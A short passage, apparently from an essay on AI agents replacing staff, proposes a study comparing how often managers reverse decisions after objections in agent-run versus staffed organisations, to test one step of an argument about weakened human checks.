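Researchers could test that missing link by following organisations as agents replace staff. They would record how often managers change a decision after employees object, and compare that rate with the rate in similar organisations that kept their staff. If managers changed their decisions just as often where agents had taken over most of the work, the third step would look weaker, at least for organisations that still answer to courts and regulators run by people.
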